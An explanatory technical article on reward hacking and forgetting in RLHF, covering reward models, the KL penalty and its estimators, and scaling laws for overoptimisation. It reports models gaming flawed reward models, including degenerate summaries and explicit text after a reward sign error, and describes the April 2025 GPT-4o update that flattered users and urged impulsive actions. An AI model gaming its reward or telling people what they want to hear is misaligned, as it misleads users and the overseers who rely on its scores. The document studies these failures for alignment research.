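# Preventing reward hacking in preference learning while keeping pre-trained knowledge

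## Preference learning, reward hacking and forgetting

Preference learning is a stage in the training of large language models. Developers take a model that can already write fluent text and adjust it towards the answers that people prefer. They train it on comparisons, in which a person, or another model standing in for one, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used in 2022 to turn GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT, and which became widely known through ChatGPT. If developers push this training too far, the model can begin to produce answers that score well without being good (reward hacking), and it can lose abilities that it had before (forgetting). Developers usually guard against both by keeping the model close to an earlier copy of itself, but this can also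 limit how much it learns from the comparisons.

### The training pipeline

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. It picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but it responds to a prompt by continuing the text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pre-trained model from Meta, gave George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later training stages, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped. Both models had learned the fact, but the later stages changed how the model presented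 it.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and built an SFT set of some 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Good example answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or tact there is often no single correct answer to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

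A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. Liu and colleagues take their pairs from a public dataset called PRISM. In one example, someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the reader should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The label does not record whether the rater chose it for the name, the greater length or the polite caveat, so a model trained on such labels has to infer the reason from many pairs.

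The reward model does this work. It is usually a copy of the language model with the last layer replaced, so that it puts out a single number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer. To connect these numbers with human choices, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. For answers A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B),

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

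Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. With a difference of 2, people prefer the answer with the higher reward about 88% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change it, and a reward has no meaning on its own. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula.

Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, and used every pair within a ranking as a comparison. They also split the labellers into groups and trained reward models with one group left out. These models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so on answers of this kind the reward model predicted a labeller's choice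 about as well as another labeller would have.

In the last stage, the language model becomes the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO) on 31,000 prompts without human labels. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs.

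### Why training finds the reward model's errors

Training maximises a proxy reward, a score meant to stand for the quality developers want, which is called the true reward. Nobody can observe the true reward directly at scale, so experimenters often substitute a more trustworthy score and call it the "gold" reward. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises but the true reward stays the same or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only when the true reward falls. When the damage grows with the amount of training, researchers also call it overoptimisation. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does badly on new examples of the task it trained on. An overoptimised policy may still earn high rewards on new prompts, but the reward itself is flawed.

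A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons between answers written by particular models. These comparisons roughly constrain its scores for similar answers but not for very different ones, so some of those scores will be too high and others too low. Training selects for high scores, so it moves the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. If the policy changed at random instead, these errors might largely cancel. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) described this shift between the text a reward model trains on and the text it later has to score in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

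A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues measured the effect in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained a series of policies to summarise Reddit posts, optimising each by a different amount against the same early reward model, and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers rated the summaries lower than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. For a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, an overoptimised policy wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with abuse and a "pls". The policy's summaries of quite different posts used much the same words. Presumably the comparisons used to train the reward model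 had included no summaries like these, so it had not learned to give them low scores.

When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters in the same study also preferred the better version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The labels themselves can be at fault too. The summarisation policies that Ziegler and colleagues trained became what they called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source. They explain that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and that some labellers checked for it as a shortcut. More labels of the same sort would only have reinforced the copying.

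For these reasons, a good score on a fixed test set is weak assurance. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that training applies the reward model only to the training prompts and the policy's own current answers, which may look quite unlike the test set. The pattern also appears with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy was a score against written marking criteria, and a model training on medical questions at first improved on both the proxy and the gold score. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy kept climbing to 72%.

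Some runs show no reward hacking. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked all 25,600 answers that a small model wrote during training against an answer key, and the average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy. However, that run lasted 100 steps, and the medical run still showed no obvious problems at that point. The two set-ups differ too much for a close comparison, but the absence of hacking in a short run is limited evidence that a longer run would avoid it.

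### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The same thing can happen in a product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering people, it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

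OpenAI trains its models against several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. This update added a new one, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. A thumbs-up is a proxy in the sense given above, because it records that someone liked an answer when they read it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, acknowledges that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

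OpenAI's checks before launch missed the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and a model that had learned to win approval would do well on those. The new reward's role is uncertain because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI gives no experiment that isolates the reward's effect.

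Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give better evidence on the mechanism in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. If each answer has a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, optimisation makes agreement more common exactly when the agreeing answers have the higher average weight. To see how often real reward models favour agreement, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement earned more reward, and less sycophantic on the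 others.

### Measuring distance from the reference model

The earlier copy from which developers measure a policy's movement is the reference model. It is frozen, and is usually the model as it stood after SFT. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the answers y to a prompt,

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y)).

This is the average, over answers drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer is under P than under Q. It is zero when P and Q are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

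The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model depends on their order. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A 99% of the time and B 1%, and after training the policy gives each half the time. Reverse KL averages over the policy's answers and is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61 nats. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers and is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64 nats. If the two models' probabilities were swapped, reverse KL would be about 0.64 nats and forward KL about 1.61.

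| What the policy does | Reference model | Policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes up a rare answer | A 99%, B 1% | A 50%, B 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Nearly drops a common answer | A 50%, B 50% | A 99%, B 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

Reverse KL is therefore more sensitive to new behaviour, such as the strange summaries above, while forward KL is more sensitive to behaviour that has disappeared. If the policy in the second row gave B zero probability, forward KL would be infinite, but reverse KL would be only 0.69. RLHF usually penalises reverse KL, which developers can estimate from the answers the policy already generates during training.

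### Two harms, and one remedy for both

Forgetting means failing, after training, on something the model got right before. The definition covers both lost knowledge and knowledge that has only become harder to elicit, because scoring a model's answers doesn't show which has happened. Researchers call the loss of other abilities during alignment training an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues found one in InstructGPT. During RLHF, performance fell below GPT-3's on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), on a test of choosing plausible continuations (HellaSwag) and on translation from French to English. Labellers still preferred the new models' answers, as did a separate group who had produced none of the training data. To the extent that human judgement can stand in for the true reward, the true reward increased despite the loss of other abilities.

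A model can forget even when it isn't trained on a reward. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which a model followed written directions through city streets. Before training, it chose the right step 80.8% of the time when the directions used left and right. After SFT on routes that used compass directions, which involved no reward model to exploit, this fell to 1.3%. Reinforcement learning on the same task raised the score to 91.8%.

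The GPT-4o update comes closest to the opposite case, reward hacking without visible forgetting. OpenAI reports no loss on its offline evaluations, which cover mathematics and coding, but it published no scores. Reward hacking and forgetting can also occur together, as in the garbled summaries, which were no longer correctly spelled or useful.

Keeping the policy close to the reference model looked like a remedy for both reward hacking and forgetting. Ziegler and colleagues used a KL penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward was valid. They also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, since their labellers judged only style. Stiennon and colleagues added that the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. As for forgetting, the reference model still has its abilities, so a policy that answers almost exactly as it does should have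 them too.

The first argument holds only if the reward model is accurate near the reference model. The sycophancy experiment casts doubt on this, because choosing among a model's own unaltered answers was enough to make agreement more common. The second argument holds only if staying close to the reference model on the training prompts also keeps the model close to it on everything else it can do. InstructGPT was trained with a KL penalty towards its SFT model, and its scores still fell.

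Keeping the policy close to the reference model also limits what it can learn. At zero distance the two are identical, so the policy has lost nothing but has also learned nothing. Some movement is clearly useful, since labellers preferred the lightly optimised summaries to those from the starting policy. Lambert writes that in most RLHF as of 2026, developers set this trade-off by subtracting a penalty from the reward, equal to the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model multiplied by a coefficient, β. Each nat of divergence therefore lowers the reward by β, whether the movement improves the answers or exploits the reward model.

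## How the KL penalty works

For a single prompt, write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to answer y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and r(y) for the proxy reward. With the KL penalty subtracted, the training objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

and training averages this over the prompts in the training set.

If β is zero, the best policy gives the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that this would happen even with a perfect reward, because the objective has no term that rewards variety. If β is above zero, the best policy is a compromise between the reward and the reference model, and it has an exact formula.

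### The optimal policy

Both sums in J average over the policy's answers, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ).

The inner denominator is almost a probability distribution, but it doesn't sum to 1. Let Z be its sum over all answers. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π, π*).

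Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same. J is therefore highest when the policy equals π*.

The optimal policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Lambert's *Lecture 10* (2026) calls this the "reward-tilted reference". Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence that updates it. DPO starts from the same formula.

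Adding a constant to every reward leaves π* unchanged, because Z absorbs it. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model so that its scores for the reference model's answers had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Answer A is harmless and dull, and its proxy reward and true reward are both 0. Answer B is better, and both its rewards are 1. Answer C is bad, with a true reward of −1, but the reward model mistakenly gives it a proxy reward of 4. The reference model produces A 70% of the time, B 29% and C 1%.

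| Policy | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 34% | 39% | 27% | 1.46 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 2% | 7% | 91% | 3.72 | −0.85 | 3.95 |

At β = 2, the policy improves a little, because B gains more probability than C. At β = 1, it is already worse than the reference model, and at β = 0.5 it gives the bad answer nine times out of ten. The proxy reward rises with each row, so a developer who watched only that column would think the policy was steadily improving. Experiments with real reward models show the same rise and fall in true reward.

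The change is abrupt because β sits inside an exponential. Relative to A, the formula multiplies C's probability by about 7 at β = 2, by 55 at β = 1 and by nearly 3,000 at β = 0.5. The reference model makes C 70 times less likely than A, but a large enough error in the reward outweighs that. The protection a given β offers therefore depends on the size of the reward model's worst errors, and is weaker if those errors have a heavy tail.

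The formula describes the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion. Ziegler and colleagues tested how close training gets in practice, using a small model and a known reward from a classifier of positive sentiment. They estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them with the formula. After two million training continuations, the policy's reward was still well below the optimum for the same KL divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. Stopping early therefore restrains the policy in addition to β.

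### One training step

In each training step, the policy writes an answer and the reward model scores it. The policy and the reference model each compute the probability of every token in the answer, and the software takes the logarithm of the ratio of each token's two probabilities. Since an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, these log-ratios add up to ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for the whole answer. The software multiplies the sum by β and subtracts this penalty from the reward.

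If β = 1 and training has raised C's probability from 1% to 10%, then when the policy samples C, the log-ratio is ln(0.10/0.01), or 2.30, and the penalised reward is 4 − 2.30 = 1.70. The algorithm compares this with a baseline, roughly the expected penalised reward for this prompt. Since 1.70 is above the baseline, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make C's tokens more probable.

Each increase in C's probability also increases its penalty. When C reaches 27%, its log-ratio is 3.29 and its penalised reward has fallen to 0.71. By then the policy gives A about half as often as the reference model does, so A's log-ratio is −0.71, and subtracting this negative number raises A's penalised reward from 0 to 0.71. B's penalised reward is also 0.71. No answer now does better than the baseline, so on average the updates cancel and the policy stays at the optimum shown in the table.

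Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy for positive sentiment without the KL penalty. One of its continuations included the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The penalty prevents text like this because the reference model gives it almost no probability.

However, fluent text isn't necessarily good. In the same project, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward while the KL term still kept the policy close to natural language. The researchers describe the output as "not gibberish but maximally bad". The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only such text, whatever the prompt.

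### Fixed and adaptive β

The simplest choice is to fix β before training. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues set it to 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts. They found, however, that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target for the KL divergence and let β vary to reach it. After each batch, they computed

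e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2,

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e).

If the target KL is 10 nats and the measured KL is 15, the relative error is 0.5. The rule caps this at 0.2 and raises β by 2%. If the KL stayed that high, β would double in about 35 updates. When the KL is below the target, β falls. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, on 24-token continuations.

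A fixed β keeps the penalty per nat constant, and the policy's distance from the reference model depends on that penalty. An adaptive β is adjusted during training to hold the distance at a chosen target. This makes runs comparable, but developers still have to decide which target to use. In the three-answer example, a target of 0.75 nats would bring β to 1 and the true reward to 0.12, less than half its starting value. The rule would also loosen the penalty on any policy that had settled below the target, even if that policy was already good. According to Lambert, developers have mostly gone back to a small fixed β, or have dropped the KL term where a program can check the answers.

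### Estimating the divergence from samples

An exact KL divergence would need a sum over every possible answer, and there are far too many, so developers estimate it from samples. The log-ratio in the training step above is the simplest estimate, usually called K1. In 2020, John Schulman, then at OpenAI, described two alternatives in a blog post, and they have become common:

K1 = ln(π/π_ref)

K2 = ½ (ln(π/π_ref))²

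K3 = π_ref/π − 1 + ln(π/π_ref)

For the policy that is optimal at β = 1, they give these values:

| Sampled answer | How often | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | −0.71 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| B | 39% | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| C | 27% | 3.29 | 5.41 | 2.33 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 1.56 | 0.75 |

K1 and K3 average to the true divergence of 0.75 nats, while K2 averages about twice that. K2 is more accurate when the two models are close together. K1 varies the most from answer to answer relative to its average, and it can be negative, although a KL divergence can't. Even its average over a batch of samples can be negative, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell note in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025). They reduce the noise with a Rao–Blackwellised estimator, a standard statistical method that replaces part of the random sampling with an exact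 average.

For estimating the divergence, K3 looks like the best of the three, since it is right on average, never negative and usually less noisy than K1. DeepSeek therefore used it in GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that became popular for training models to reason. But training also needs the gradient of the divergence, which gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters, and a good estimate of the divergence can give a bad estimate of the gradient.

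### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

The policy's parameters affect the divergence through the log-ratio of each answer and through how often the policy gives that answer. Training software applies automatic differentiation after the answers have been sampled and treats them as fixed, so the resulting gradient includes the effect on the log-ratios but not the effect on the sampling.

InstructGPT and other PPO systems avoid this by putting the estimate in the reward, as in the training step above. The software treats the estimate as a plain number and pushes each sampled answer's log-probability up or down in proportion to it. With K1, the average of these pushes is exactly the gradient of reverse KL. GRPO instead adds the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and differentiates it directly. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and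 Munos, 2025) shows what each estimate does when it is differentiated this way.

K1 in the loss does nothing useful. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the gradient. The remaining terms push every sampled answer down equally, and since probabilities must sum to 1, these pushes cancel on average and leave only noise. K2 in the loss gives the right gradient, although it is the worst estimate of the KL value. It is half the squared log-ratio, so its gradient pushes each answer in proportion to its log-ratio. K3 in the loss gives the gradient of forward KL. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) proves that K2 in the loss and K1 in the reward are interchangeable when the answers come from the current policy. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) classifies the three the same way, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a hybrid that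 takes its value from K3 and its gradient from K2.

K3 in the loss is weakest where a developer worried about reward hacking would want it to be strong. It pushes against an answer with weight 1 − π_ref/π, which can't exceed 1 however much more probable the answer has become. For answer C at 27%, the weight is 0.96, compared with 3.29 for the correct gradient. Tang and Munos show that the optimal policy changes as a result, to

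π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-answer example at β = 2, this formula gives C 46% of the time, compared with 6% under the intended objective, and the true reward is −0.27 instead of 0.32. The same β can therefore give a mild improvement or a badly hacked policy, depending on one line of code. Real systems apply K3 to each token separately, so their results won't follow the formula exactly.

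When an answer has become much rarer than it was, K3 in the loss gives it too large a weight instead. If the policy gives an answer a hundredth as often as the reference model, the correct weight is −4.6, but K3's weight is −99. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes noisy updates and unstable training to these large weights. To correct this, DeepSeek multiplies K3 by the ratio between the current policy's probability and that of the slightly older policy that wrote the answers. Because this ratio depends on the current parameters, automatic differentiation now includes their effect on sampling, which it had missed.

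The experimental results largely match the mathematics. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and found that K1 in the loss had almost the same effect as no penalty. K2 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference model than K3 did, and rewards were steadier. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studies models that refine a whole text instead of writing it token by token. In its experiments, a policy with K1 in the loss learned at first and then collapsed, while one with K2 stayed stable.

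Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with several values of β. K1 in the loss made some runs unstable. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried, probably because K3 is never negative, so it also penalizes answers that have become too rare and makes them rarer still. For an answer at a hundredth of its original probability, K3 is about 94.

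K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both trained stably, but K1 scored higher. With Qwen at β = 0.05, K1 reached 64.0% on a set of mathematics problems, against 61.3% for K3. On college biology questions, which were not part of the training, the scores were 64.7% and 52.5%. With Llama, the gain was larger in mathematics and small elsewhere.

This comparison changes both the estimator and its place in the objective. Another test by Shah and colleagues keeps K3 as the estimator but puts it in both the reward and the loss. This supplies both parts of the gradient, so it should correct the error. After 150 steps at β = 0.1, that version scored 59% on the biology questions, against 44% for K3 in the loss alone. In mathematics the two scored almost the same, at 60% and 59%.

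Tang and Munos found conditions in which the choice between K3 in the loss and the correct gradient hardly matters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kind of problems with β = 0.001, and both methods gave about the same reward at each distance from the reference model. They attribute this to the policy staying close to the reference model, where forward and reverse KL are nearly equal. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, a task in which the two models start much further apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence between them, but K3 made little progress.

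The same experiment exposed another error in many implementations, which penalise each token only for its own log-ratio even though an early token affects every token after it. If the first few words commit the policy to an odd kind of answer, they also cause the later divergence. Gradients that accounted for this reduced the divergence faster.

Tang and Munos, Liu, Liu and colleagues, and Shah and colleagues all trained models on problems whose answers a program or a stronger model could supply. Their results are good evidence about stability and test scores, but they don't measure how the choice affects reward hacking against a flawed reward model. The three-answer arithmetic suggests that the choice could matter more there.

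### What the penalty misses and what it costs

Even a correctly implemented penalty is computed only on the training prompts. Two policies that answer those prompts identically receive the same penalty, even if one can no longer translate French. The penalty protects other abilities only indirectly, because the same parameters produce all of the model's answers. Lambert recounts in *Regularization* that this was not enough for InstructGPT, so its developers added ordinary pre-training text to the training objective to restore the lost performance.

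Even on the training prompts, a policy can lose behaviour and incur only a small penalty, because the penalty uses reverse KL. If one kind of answer makes up 10% of what the reference model writes, a policy that drops it and keeps the others in proportion has a KL divergence of only −ln(0.9), or about 0.11 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.005 units of reward.

The three-answer example also shows the drawback of penalising useful and harmful changes alike. The ideal policy would always give B. It would have a true reward of 1 and a KL divergence from the reference model of ln(1/0.29), or 1.24 nats. At β = 1, its objective value would be 1 − 1.24 = −0.24, which is worse than the 0.33 for leaving the reference model untrained. Lowering β reduces the penalty for shifting towards either B or C, and no value of β raises the true reward of the policy that maximises the objective above about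 0.32. Only a more accurate reward, or a penalty that treats B and C differently, would do better.

The KL penalty may help very little where the reward is reliable. DeepSeek reports that different subjects need penalties of different strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can give better results. Shah and colleagues' scores fit this. When they raised β from 0.05 to 0.1 with K1 in the reward, Qwen's score fell from 64.0% to 61.4% in mathematics and from 64.7% to 51.7% in biology. Before training, the model had scored at most 39.8% in biology, so a larger β held it closer to a worse starting point. Part of the improvement from training may have been in format rather than knowledge, since the model had scored only 17.3% before training when the questions came in a chat layout.

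*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights each token's penalty by the original model's confidence at that point, so the policy can explore where confidence was low but has to stay close to the original model where it was high. This worked better than the standard penalty on addition problems, including some with more digits than the original model had trained on. The method relies on the original model's confidence being justified, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't solve overconfidence. It also doesn't account for the reward model's errors. An answer like C may well lie where the original model's confidence was low, and the weighting would then make that answer easier for the policy to reach.

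## How reward changes as the model moves away from the reference

In the three-answer example, weakening the KL penalty first raised the true reward a little and then lowered it well below its starting value. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in real language models and fitted curves to it. Later studies of overoptimisation often reuse their set-up.

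### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, as the gold reward instead of paying labellers for judgements at every distance from the reference model. They generated pairs of answers and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons, a tenth of which they kept for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averages 0 and the variance is 1.

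They optimised the proxy reward using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's parameters, but the distribution of the answers it keeps moves further from the reference model's as n grows.

One of the prompts Gao and colleagues used was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy and n = 10, the winning answer was "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100, an answer about a tornado won, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000, the winner was an answer about potholes, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model makes mistakes too, since it scored the pothole answer above the sponge. The experiments measure how far a proxy departs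 from the gold model that labelled its data. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments leave out any gap between those labels and what people want.

### The two curves

Let d be the square root of the reverse KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the gain in gold reward. The fitted curves are

best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b ln d).

The coefficient a determines how fast the reward rises at first, and b determines how strongly the curve bends down. Both values differ between the two methods and between proxies.

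The best-of-n curve has slope a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/2b, where the gain is a²/4b. (A caption in the paper labels a/2b as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) With the made-up values a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
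| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.6 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Three quarters of the available gain comes in the first nat.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then sampled up to 60,000 answers (about 10 nats), and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain. It can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but they kept it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed another coefficient. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

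Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward held up for longer. More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons clearly improved the results, but training four times on the same comparisons had no effect. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than a smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

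Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting answers with a high proxy reward then selects partly for noise, but gold reward still rises by half a unit on average for each extra unit of proxy reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to a shift towards answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, which Ziegler and colleagues had described.

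### The KL penalty as early stopping

In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues turned the KL penalty back on and varied its strength, β. A larger β kept the policy closer to the reference model, but the gold reward at any given distance was the same as without a penalty. Stopping an unpenalised run early would have given the same gold reward.

The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance from the reference model, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. This fits the penalised objective, which favours the policy with the highest proxy reward at a given distance.

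Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training run. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, which slows the policy's drift from the reference model even when β is zero. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and the researchers don't know why.

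If the penalty works like early stopping, setting it high enough to prevent a decline may also stop the policy before it reaches the peak. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) repeated the set-up with open models and deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a β of 0.2, which significantly reduced the final gold reward. When the researchers combined several reward models and trained on a cautious estimate of the reward, a β of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced the final gold reward.

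Other kinds of constraint can raise the gold reward at a given distance. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) trains the reward model both to score its training answers and to predict their text. During reinforcement learning, any token to which the reward model gives almost no probability receives the lowest possible value. The policy can then move far from the reference model, as long as it stays among answers the reward model has data on. Its gold reward kept rising at distances where the gold reward of policies with an ordinary KL penalty, at several strengths, had begun to fall. Replacing the reference model during training can also help. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), doing so gave a higher gold reward than either a fixed or a gradually falling β. The early-stopping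 result therefore applies to penalties towards one fixed reference model.

### Why KL cannot compare different methods

Gao and colleagues didn't have to estimate the KL divergence of best-of-n from samples, because there is a formula for it:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

We can derive the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the reference model by ranking the reference model's possible answers by proxy reward on a scale from 0 to 1. A single answer sampled from the reference model is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The best of n answers falls at rank u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n sampling makes an answer of that rank n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable as the reference model does. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio under best-of-n sampling, ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). The average of ln u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

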